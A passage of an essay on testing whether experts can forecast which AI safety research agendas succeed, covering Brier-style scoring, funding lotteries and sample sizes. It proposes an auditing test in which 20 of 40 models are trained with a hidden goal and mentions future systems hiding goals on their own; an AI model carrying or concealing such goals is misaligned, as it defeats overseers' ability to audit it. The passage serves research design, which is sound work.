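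The rules would need to define "sort". An independent institute could prepare the 40 models, train a hidden goal into 20 of them, and give both teams the same time and computing power. Someone who guessed would get about 20 right. The second requirement matters because interpretability adds little if reading the models' outputs works just as well. If nobody ran the test, the organisers would cancel the question.

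Respondents would also answer a matching question about what happens if funders don't announce the grants. Someone who says 45% with the money and 30% without it thinks $10 million would raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points. That is close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted to learn from their tractability question, but a number like this can turn out wrong.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If the auditors succeed, a forecast of 45% scores 0.30 (0.55²) and one of 80% scores 0.04. A person who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, so an expert with a higher average would have scored better by doing the same.

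Forecasts of whether an agenda will succeed if funded can mislead, because funders tend to support agendas that already look good. Funded agendas might therefore succeed more often even if the money made no difference. A funder could avoid this by listing several agendas it would be happy to support and choosing among them by lottery. Forecasters would then know that being chosen was not evidence that an agenda was better.

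Testing whether experts can predict which research will succeed would take more than a handful of questions. Someone who can pick the more successful of two agendas 65% of the time would get half or fewer right in about 12% of sets of 20 questions, but almost never in sets of 100. The questions would also have to set about equally hard goals for each agenda. Otherwise, evaluations would look more successful than theory just because modest goals are easier to write for evaluations. Finding goals that researchers planted in a model is also only a stand-in for finding goals that a future system hides on its own.

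Existing questions are looser. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on the prediction site Manifold whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would be able to see a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The question has a deadline, but people could disagree about what counts as "useful" or "unfamiliar". It also isn't conditional on funding, so the answer won't show whether more money for interpretability would have helped.

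Forecasts take years to score, but past research problems offer a quicker test. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested giving such a problem to a model whose training ended before anyone solved it, or to people from another subfield who don't know the outcome, and comparing their proposals with what worked. Researchers could test predictions about agendas the same way. For example, people from outside interpretability could read what was known at the start of 2024 and predict whether sparse autoencoders or simple probes would be better at detecting harmful requests, a question DeepMind's team answered a year later.
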